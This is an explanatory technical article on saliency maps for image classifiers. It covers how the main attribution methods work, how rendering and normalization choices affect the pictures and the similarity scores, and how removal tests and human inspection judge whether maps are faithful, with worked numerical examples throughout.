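# Judging saliency maps by how they look: visual inspection, noise measures and randomization checks

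## What a saliency map claims, and what would make it faithful

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that turns an image into one number for each class on a fixed list, such as greyhound, soup bowl or eel. A saliency map is an array with one score per pixel or region of the image, which should show how much that pixel or region mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view the array as a picture, with high scores shown as bright or strongly colored areas. Papers also call it a heatmap or attribution map. Developers use these maps to debug models, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, imagine a doctor who gets a prediction from a scan together with the part of the scan that led to it.

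Many saliency methods (procedures that take a model and an input and return a map) are in use, and they disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order. Choosing a method therefore requires some idea of what a good map would be.

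### The class score and its gradient

Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $S_c(x)$ is the class score, the number the network computes for class $c$ just before the softmax. The softmax is the last step, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Most methods explain the score rather than the probability. The probability of "greyhound" can rise merely because the score of another breed fell, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for using raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

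The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount and every other pixel stays fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes the derivatives used in training, computes them all in one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues justify reading the gradient as a measure of pixel importance by starting from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters to the class score $S_c$. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of $S_c$ at that image.

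### Seven ways to compute a map

The simplest method returns the gradient itself:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Both methods use the gradient at a single point, which goes wrong where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both methods assign zero importance to the only input, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output.

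Integrated gradients, which they proposed as the remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of any signal, and for images it is often plain black. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output changed. The scores always add up to the change in output, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral.

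SmoothGrad is a wrapper for other methods. Daniel Smilkov and colleagues, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), add random noise to the image several times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* reports the suggested settings for SmoothGrad as about 50 noisy copies of the image and a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. The rationale is that training does not require a network's gradient to be smooth, so the gradient fluctuates over tiny changes in the input, and averaging reduces these fluctuations. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the score function, though this is no longer true if one takes absolute values before averaging. A SmoothGrad map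 therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the image.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the incoming derivative through only if the unit was active, meaning that its input was positive when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative derivative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

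where $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from the layer above. Suppose three units had inputs 1, −1 and 2, and the derivatives 0.4, 1.1 and −0.5 arrive from above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0 and −0.5, guided backpropagation 0.4, 0 and 0. An older relative, the deconvolutional network or DeconvNet, checks only the sign of the arriving signal and passes on 0.4, 1.1 and 0. After this filtering the result is no longer the derivative of the score. It also cannot show which inputs pull the score down, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note, and experiments have cast doubt on how much it depends on the trained weights at all.

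Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass the image through layers of small sliding filters and end up with a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps $A^k$. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average derivative of the score over its $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and drops the negative part:

$$E_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

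Software then stretches this small grid over the image, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score and hands it down through the network in shares. If unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

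$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, the scores in each layer have the same total as those in the layer above, so the pixel scores sum to the class score. A small positive $\epsilon$ prevents division by values close to zero but makes this sum slightly inexact. A second rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to one. For ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that layers usually add), the $\epsilon$ rule gives the same map as gradient times input when $\epsilon$ is negligible, even though the two methods are derived quite differently.

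### Faithful and plausible are different things

Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person expects to be relevant. The two can differ even in a model with three weights.

The function $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0\cdot x_3$, applied to an "image" of three pixels with values (1, 3, 5), outputs 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. Its gradient is the vector of weights, (2, −1, 0), and gradient times input is (2, −3, 0). The third pixel is the brightest and the one a viewer would notice first, but it has no effect on the output, so both maps correctly give it zero. A map that highlighted the third pixel would be wrong, even though it would look sensible to anyone who saw only the image.

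The other methods produce no new maps here. Noise does not change the gradient of a linear function, so SmoothGrad returns (2, −1, 0) again. LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ returns (2, −3, 0). The function has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation and no feature maps for Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients with a black baseline averages a gradient that is the same everywhere, so it equals gradient times input, (2, −3, 0).

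*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also works through the linear case, but gives half this last result, (1, −1.5, 0). Those scores violate completeness, because they sum to −0.5, while going from the black image to this one changes the output by −1. The half comes from an extra factor $\alpha$ inside the integral, which appears if one differentiates the whole expression $f(\alpha x)$ with respect to $x$ instead of taking the gradient of $f$ at the point $\alpha x$, as the definition requires. Halving every score changes neither the order of the pixels nor the look of a normalized picture, so the error doesn't affect comparisons between maps.

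A more interesting disagreement is over which pixel matters most. By size, the gradient puts the first pixel on top and gradient times input the second. I don't think either can count as the mistaken one, because they answer different questions:

- The gradient gives the effect of raising a pixel by one unit.
- Gradient times input gives how much of the present output would go away if the pixel were black.

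Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make much the same distinction for real networks, between what change would make an image more or less like a car, which derivatives measure, and what in the image is evidence of a car. So calling a map "faithful" is a definite claim only once someone has specified what kind of dependence the map should show.

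Samek and colleagues use a handwritten 3 to show that a map can look right without being informative. A map that highlights only the whole digit looks tidy but doesn't help explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8 or 9. A more useful map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes, because blank pixels are part of the evidence.

Tests that compare a map with a human-drawn box around the object can favor the less faithful map, because a classifier may well use the surroundings too. Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to coincide with the object, and they used their maps to locate objects with some success. But when Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the network used the leaf, a map that stayed inside the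 box would score better but be less faithful.

### Removing pixels and watching the score

The obvious way to test faithfulness is to take away what the map ranks highly and see whether the output moves. This is a removal test. In the version by Samek and colleagues, the map ranks the regions of the image, and the experimenter destroys them one after another, most relevant first, and records the class score after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the run:

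$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

averaged over many images. A large value means that the score fell early and far. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image. Each of their three datasets contributed 5,040 images, and removal in random order served as the comparison.

The three-pixel model is small enough to run by hand, with "removal" meaning that a pixel becomes zero.

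| Ranking | Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, with sign | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −3, −3, 0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient, by size | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −3, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 3, 2, 1 | −1, −1, 2, 0 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, by size | 2, 1, 3 | −1, 2, 0, 0 | −1.25 |

The ranking in the bottom row starts with the second pixel. Setting that pixel to zero moves the output from −1 to 2, the largest change that any single removal can make, and gradient times input predicted it exactly. Yet this ranking comes last, behind a ranking by brightness that doesn't use the model, because the pixel was holding the output down and only falls in the output raise the AOPC. Keeping the sign of the scores fixes this, as the top row shows. Counting changes in either direction would also give credit for removing this pixel first, but that is a different test.

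The AOPC also depends only on how a map orders the pixels. The signed gradient (2, −1, 0) puts them in the same order as (2, −3, 0), so both get 0.75, although the two maps give the second pixel different values.

Deletion and insertion curves are variants of the same test. Deletion removes pixels as described above and is usually summarized by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Insertion starts with an uninformative image, such as a blurred copy, and restores pixels in the map's order. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly. In the linear model with a black starting image, the two tests give the same information because each pixel contributes the same amount whatever else is present. The average output during insertion is 0.75, 0, −1 and −1.25 for the four rankings, identical to the AOPC.

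Deleting or restoring pixels one at a time doesn't reliably measure each pixel's importance when pixels interact. Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ with both pixels equal to 1. Setting either pixel to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so whichever is deleted first appears to account for the whole output. If both pixels start at 0 instead, restoring the first changes nothing and restoring the second raises the output to 1, so the second appears to account for all of it. Real networks have many such interactions, and their scores can also drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

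### Why pictures became the usual evidence

We can measure a classifier's accuracy because people have labeled the test images, but nobody can label the correct saliency map for a real network. In the three-pixel model, we can read the correct map off the weights. A real network has millions of weights, and to know its correct map we would first need to know what they jointly do with an image, which is what the map was supposed to show.

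Part of the difficulty would remain even if we knew the network perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe attribution as an underdetermined problem, because one prediction has to be divided among as many unknown scores as there are pixels. For the linear model, the map (0, 0, −1) satisfies completeness because it sums to −1, even though it assigns everything to the pixel that has no effect on the output. Requiring a score of zero for any input the function doesn't depend on rules out that map, but it leaves the choice of baseline open. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). Both correctly account for the change in output between the baseline and the image.

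Sundararajan and colleagues turned to requirements of this kind because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model or from damage done by altering the image. Most people just looked at the maps, which was easier. *Saliency Maps* sums up much of the field's evaluation as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already".

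In the chapter's example, VGG-16, a standard network, classifies a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 percent. The gradient map and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. We can't determine which map is faithful by looking at them. Almost anyone would reject the Grad-CAM map on sight, perhaps rightly, but the network may have responded to something in the region of the book, which would make that map the faithful one.

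## Rendering maps and scoring how alike they are

Software had to turn arrays of scores into colors to produce the three maps of the dog and the book. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, so its gradient consists of 150,528 scores, some positive and some negative, with no fixed upper limit. Rendering converts these scores into a picture with one color per pixel. It covers pooling the channels, dealing with the sign, normalizing, clipping, choosing colors, enlarging coarse maps and laying the result over the photograph. *SmoothGrad* devotes a section to such steps because they can have a large effect on the impression a map makes. Several of them also come before any numerical comparison, so they change similarity scores too.

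### From raw scores to one number per pixel

Pooling combines a pixel's three channel scores into one. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), which explains classifiers of grain images, lists four rules for $C$ channels with scores $R_i$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \max_i R_i, \qquad \max_i |R_i|, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i^2}$$

If one pixel has channel scores (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1), their means are 0 and 1, so the first pixel looks irrelevant. Their root mean squares are 2.45 and 1, so the first pixel looks more than twice as important as the second. In a gradient map, the sum (three times the mean) is the effect of brightening all channels equally, which is zero for the first pixel because red and green cancel. The norm (the root mean square times $\sqrt{3}$) is the largest effect per unit that any change of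 color could have. A map of sums therefore leaves out a pixel whose color matters but whose brightness doesn't, while a map of norms doesn't show the direction of any effect. For integrated gradients, the sum has the advantage of preserving completeness.

The cancellation can be much stronger in text models, which represent each word by hundreds of numbers. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) summed the scores over those numbers to get one score per word. They think positive and negative scores cancelling out partly explains why their results for text differed from their results for images.

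Negative scores can be kept and shown in a second color, converted to absolute values, or set to zero. For plain gradients on photographs, *SmoothGrad* gives a good reason to take absolute values. If a classifier recognizes a dark ball on a bright background, brightening the ball lowers the score, so its gradient is negative. The gradient would be positive for a white ball on a dark background, but it marks the ball in both cases. Handwritten digits are always white on black in the usual dataset, so there the sign is informative and worth keeping.

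For gradient times input and integrated gradients, a negative score means that a pixel counts against the class. Taking absolute values makes this evidence look the same as evidence for the class, and setting negative scores to zero makes it look irrelevant. Grad-CAM's formula sets negative values to zero, so comparing its map with a map of absolute integrated gradients means comparing evidence for the class with evidence both for and against it. The order of summing channels and taking absolute values also matters. A pixel with channel scores (3, −3, 0) gets 0 if the sum comes first and 6 if the absolute values come first.

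Whether losing the sign is a problem depends on the purpose. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) took absolute values because its reference masks marked only where the relevant signal was, not its direction, so the sign was irrelevant.

Normalization then brings the scores into a fixed range. Dividing by the largest absolute value gives a range of −1 to 1 and leaves zero at zero. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest, which gives a range of 0 to 1 but moves zero. The map (4, −3, 2, −1) becomes (1, 0, 0.71, 0.29), and a pixel with no effect would get 0.43. On a gray scale, the strongest evidence against the class is black and an irrelevant pixel is mid-gray. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but min-max scaling then turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), so the last pixel appears to have no importance.

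Both forms of normalization hide the overall size of the scores. A map and a copy with every score multiplied by 1,000 produce the same picture, so a viewer cannot tell from brightness which of two images changed the network's output more. A viewer also cannot check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Adebayo and colleagues still scaled their maps to between −1 and 1, arguing that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures.

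### How one pixel can blacken a map

Gradient maps often have a few pixels that score far higher than the rest. Suppose a map has 1,000 pixels. One pixel scores 100, 200 pixels on the object score 2 each, and the other 799 score 0.5 each. Software divides each score by the largest and shows the results as gray levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Pixels | Raw score | Gray level without clipping | Gray level after clipping at 2 |
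|---|---|---|---|
| 1 outlier | 100 | 255 | 255 |
| 200 on the object | 2 | 5 | 255 |
| 799 in the background | 0.5 | 1 | 64 |

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling value. Without it, the viewer sees a white dot on what looks like a black square. The ceiling here is the 99th percentile, the value that 99 percent of the pixels do not exceed. *SmoothGrad* found this sufficient in practice.

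After clipping, the outlier looks like any pixel on the object, although it holds 11 percent of the map's total. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the same rule gives about 500 pixels the same value, which erases their order. A removal test deletes those pixels first, so it should use the unclipped scores.

Outliers also make the maximum a poor yardstick for comparing maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that the largest of many random draws from, say, a normal distribution keeps growing with the number of draws, whereas other percentiles settle down. Dividing by it adds variation to any difference between maps. They regard the maximum as suitable for display, but for measuring distances they divide a map of $H$ by $W$ pixels by its root mean square:

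$$\frac{A_{h,w}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'} A_{h',w'}^2}}$$

In the example the root mean square is 3.3, so the object pixels get 0.60 instead of 0.02. The root mean square is a better choice here than the more familiar standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, which means "no contribution", rather than from the map's mean, which has no particular meaning here.

### Colors, enlargement and the photograph underneath

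A sequential color scale runs from dark to light and suits maps without negative scores. A diverging scale, such as blue, gray and red, has a neutral color in the middle and suits signed maps if zero lands on that color. After min-max scaling, zero usually lands elsewhere. For the scores (4, −3, 2, −1), the middle of the scale corresponds to a raw score of 0.5, so a pixel with a score of 0.3 would look slightly blue, as if it counted against the class.

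Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, showed 455 people maps in three color scales, including one designed for people with color vision deficiency. Participants with and without visual impairments performed about equally well, but those with impairments reported less confidence, and the accessible scale did not close that gap. The equal performance is weak evidence that legibility doesn't matter, because participants did little better than chance. Average recall was 0.70 and specificity 0.33, so they gave a positive answer in 70 percent of the cases that called for one and in 67 percent of those that didn't.

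Coarse maps have to be enlarged to match the image. If Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell has to cover 32 by 32 pixels. Copying the cell's score to all of them produces a blocky picture. Bilinear interpolation blends neighboring cells to give soft transitions, and according to *Winsor-CAM* (2025) most Grad-CAM software uses it by default. The smooth map looks more precise than the grid it came from.

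Interpolation also affects any later step that keeps only scores above a threshold. Between the center of a cell with score 0 and the center of a neighbor with score 1, the interpolated values rise evenly over 32 pixels. A threshold of 0.3 therefore keeps a strip about 6 pixels wide inside the cell that scored 0, but it keeps none of that cell if scores are copied instead of interpolated.

Enlarging a map can also change the total of its scores. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, describe a network that averages image patches in 2-by-2 blocks. They undo the averaging by copying each score to its four patches and dividing by 4, which keeps the sum the same. Without the division, the total would be four times too large. A normalized picture would look the same, but a completeness check or a sum of maps from several layers would be wrong.

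The last step is to lay the map over the photograph, often at half transparency. In grayscale, a bright photo pixel of 200 with a map value of 0 then comes out at 100, while a dark photo pixel of 20 with a map value of 160 comes out at 90, so the pixel the map scores as irrelevant looks brighter. Colored overlays reduce this problem, but the photograph still supplies a crisp outline of the object even if the map contains none. Printing the map on its own next to the overlay helps.

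Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect on the scores themselves. *SmoothGrad* notes that a black and white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none there. And if black has the value 0, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always score 0, even when the classifier correctly predicts a black ball.

### Rank correlation with and without signs

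Looking at two maps side by side gives only a rough idea of how alike they are, so papers also report similarity scores. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each pixel's score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

Here $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the pixel ranks in the two maps, the numerator is their covariance, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means the pixels have the same order in both maps, and −1 means the order is reversed. If no two pixels in a map share a score, the formula simplifies to $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of pixel $i$ and $n$ is the number of pixels.

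| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Map B | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Rank in A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank in B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. With absolute values, both maps become (4, 3, 2, 1) and the correlation is 1.0. An absolute-value rendering would also make them look identical, even though the second and third pixels each count as evidence for the class in one map and against it in the other.

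The score uses only the order of the pixel values, so normalization doesn't change it, and clipping changes it only by creating ties. The score also doesn't depend on where pixels lie, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way leaves it unchanged. But shifting one map slightly can change the score drastically. If a map of vertical stripes one pixel wide is moved sideways by one pixel, its correlation with the original is about −1, though a viewer would call the two nearly identical.

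Rank correlation also gives every pixel equal weight, including the thousands that viewers would ignore. Suppose that two maps have the same top 1 percent of pixels in the same order, but rank the remaining 99 percent independently of each other. Their rank correlation is about 0.03. Yet if the remaining scores are tiny, both pictures show the same bright object on black.

Pixels that are zero in both maps can raise the rank correlation between them. In gradient times input maps of a handwritten digit, the black background gets exactly zero in both maps. If 80 percent of the pixels are zero and the other scores are unrelated, the correlation without signs is about 0.98, because the background takes the lowest ranks in both maps. With signs, the zeros sit in the middle of the ranking and the expected correlation is 0. Taking absolute values can therefore make unrelated maps score as almost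 identical, which is one reason integrated gradients did better or worse on randomization tests depending on how signs were treated.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from research on image quality and takes the position of pixels into account. It compares the two maps inside a small window, moves the window across the image and averages the results. For one window,

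$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\bar{A}\bar{B}}{C_1 + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the mean scores of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the maps. The first factor compares average brightness. The second is large when the scores rise and fall together with similar contrast. The constants prevent division by values close to zero, and the usual choice is $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the width of the range of possible values.

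Take two patches with equal means, variances of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that $C_2 = 0.0009$. The first factor is 1, and

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2(0.02) + 0.0009}{0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009} = \frac{0.0409}{0.0809} \approx 0.51$$

The constant hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal if normalization has squeezed the scores, because two almost black patches then count as alike regardless of the faint pattern inside them. Suppose an outlier elsewhere in each map makes all other scores 50 times smaller, as in the blackened map above. The variances fall to 0.000016 and the covariance to 0.000008, so the constant dominates and SSIM rises to 0.98. Even if the covariance had been −0.02 before the squeezing, meaning that the patches tend to vary in opposite directions, SSIM would be 0.95.

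A wrong value of $L$ has the same effect. Software that assumes pixel values from 0 to 255 uses $C_2 \approx 58.5$, and if the maps run from 0 to 1, the patches score 0.999.

SSIM depends on window size because two maps can share a broad layout but differ in detail. For example, two maps might both average 0.3 in the left half and 0.7 in the right, with independent noise of variance 0.01 added to each. In a window that fits inside one half, the maps share only their mean, and SSIM is about 0.04. A window that covers equal parts of both halves also includes the shared layout, which adds 0.04 to the covariance and to both variances, raising SSIM to about 0.80. Adebayo and colleagues used a 5 by 5 pixel window, so their scores mostly reflect fine texture.

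Unrelated noise gets an SSIM close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that no map without negative covariance has a lower expected score.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

A third approach compares the edges in the two maps. A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, summarizes the directions of brightness changes. ("Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to its neighbors and has nothing to do with the class score.) At each pixel, software takes the horizontal difference $g_x$ and the vertical difference $g_y$ between neighboring values and computes the strength and direction of the change:

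$$m = \sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}, \qquad \theta = \arctan(g_y/g_x) \bmod 180^\circ$$

The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) method divides each map into square cells and adds up the gradient strengths in each cell by direction, typically in nine bins of 20 degrees. It then normalizes the histograms over groups of neighboring cells and joins them into one list. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' lists.

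Adebayo and colleagues computed HOG with cells of 16 by 16 pixels. An edge can move several pixels inside such a cell with little effect on the similarity score, so HOG tolerates small shifts much better than rank correlation does. Adding a constant to every value in a map changes nothing, and the normalization removes most differences in contrast. Flat areas contribute almost nothing, however bright they are. Two maps that both trace the outlines in a photograph will therefore get a high similarity score, even if the object inside the outline is bright in one map and dark in the other.

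The angle runs only to 180 degrees, so a change from dark to bright counts the same as one from bright to dark, and a map and its exact negative have identical histograms. SSIM has a related problem because flipping the sign of every score gives the two maps means of opposite sign and a negative covariance. Both factors can then be negative, which makes their product positive. The table compares a map with its negative. For SSIM, it uses a patch with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes $L = 2$.

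| Score | Similarity of a map to its negative |
|---|---|
| Spearman with signs | −1 |
| Spearman with absolute values | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.88 |
| HOG correlation | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG on signed maps, but only the signed rank correlation reliably detects when the signs of many pixels reverse together. SSIM and HOG do fall when the signs of individual pixels flip at random, because this also changes the local pattern.

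The scores can also disagree on real maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared integrated gradients maps from an image classifier before and after replacing some of its weights with random ones. The rank correlation was close to zero, but SSIM stayed clearly above zero and was about twice as high for maps that included the multiplication by $x - x'$ as for maps without it. The multiplication adds the pattern of the same photograph to both maps, which raises their SSIM but not the correlation of their signed ranks.

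To find out what counts as a low value, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero. The highest value between two noise maps was 0.08, for HOG. These figures give a baseline for noise, but not for two unrelated maps of the same photograph, which one would need to judge an SSIM of, say, 0.3.

### How far the choices move the results

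Four pooling rules, three treatments of sign, three normalizations and the choice of whether to clip already allow 72 pipelines. A researcher who tries several and reports the most favorable one will overstate the result, even without meaning to. Researchers therefore have to fix these choices before the comparison.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tries ten pooling rules and reports the best one for each method and metric. If the rules' results differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of ten would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best rule can also favor methods that produce negative scores, because four of the ten rules are versions of the others that first set negative scores to zero. Those four change nothing for a method that never produces negative scores, so it gets at most six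 different attempts.

The way attribution scores are normalized can have a large effect on results. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used these scores to predict where people look in a scene as they hear a sentence. With negative scores set to zero, all four models showed the expected effect before the object was mentioned. The effect remained in three models when the scores were shifted so that the smallest was zero, in two with a softmax, and in none without normalization. This could mean, as the paper suggests, that negative scores are uninformative for this task. A study that tried only one of the four options would not have shown that the result depended on the choice.

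The best option can also vary with the kind of map. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) tested post-processing on maps for heart signals. Taking absolute values worked best for maps of the standard 12-lead recording. When the researchers transferred such maps to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the heart's activity, plain scaling gave the best overlap, and taking absolute values lowered the rank correlation to −0.07.

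Thresholds are the best-studied case, because many evaluations keep only the highest-scoring pixels and measure their overlap with a region an expert marked. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, evaluated seven methods on skin images and found that different thresholds gave contradictory rankings. To fix this, she proposes computing the overlap at many thresholds and using the area under the resulting curve.

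Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, asked which form of expert marking best fits a method's maps: the exact region, its outline, a bounding box or a point. They ranked the four forms once with metrics for full scores and once with metrics for thresholded maps, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Tau was 0.67 for simple two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for brain scans and for three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for chest scans, where the best form changed for three of four methods. These rankings compare markings, so they don't show that thresholds would change which saliency method scores best. Some formulas also differ between the two sets of metrics in more than the threshold.

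Not every study finds such instability. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* smoothed its maps, scaled them to the 99th percentile and compared its default fixed threshold with the best threshold for each method and task. The scores hardly differed, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. This supports the default, but the comparison covered only the best thresholds, and Aksoy's reversals appeared across a wider range.

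Fixing the processing steps in advance prevents researchers from choosing them after seeing the results, but the same steps can still affect methods differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes the absolute values of every map and applies min-max scaling before computing any metric, so that differences in scale cannot affect the comparison. Taking absolute values removes the signs from gradient maps but doesn't change maps whose scores are all positive. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states the settings for each metric. When a metric calls for absolute values and normalization, the software divides by the largest absolute value. The pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, uses absolute values without normalization. This detail lets another group repeat the comparison and change one step at a time.

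## How well people judge a model from its maps

Once the rendering is fixed, people use the maps to make different kinds of judgments. Developers run several saliency methods on a few photographs and keep the one whose maps look most sensible. Testers check a model's maps for signs that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the background. Users study the maps of past predictions to work out what the model will do next.

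Researchers can score testers by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who notices it, and users by counting how often their predictions match the model's output. Developers choosing a saliency method have no right answer to check against, because nobody knows the correct maps for an ordinary network. The best available evidence is whether the maps people like also help them find flaws and predict outputs.

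### How a highlighted object becomes a reason to trust the model

The typical mistake is to recognize a dog in a photograph, see that the map highlights it, and conclude that the model recognized the dog too, for much the same reasons. But the map shows only a location, and it is the viewer who knows that the dog there is what matters. A model with a quite different rule could have produced a map that highlights the same place.

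In *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of an octopus as "eel" with a probability of 70 percent, and the SmoothGrad map mostly highlights the animal. If the caption had been "octopus", the same map would have seemed to be evidence that the network can recognize an octopus.

A highlighted object is weaker evidence that a model is sound the more often a faulty model's maps would highlight it too. Suppose that 90 percent of a sound model's maps highlight the object, as do 80 percent of a faulty model's, and that a viewer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. After seeing one map that highlights the object, the viewer should put the chance that the model is sound at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. A viewer who assumed that only 10 percent of a faulty model's maps would highlight the object would put it at 90 percent. Someone who sees maps from only one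 model can't tell from them which assumption is closer to the truth.

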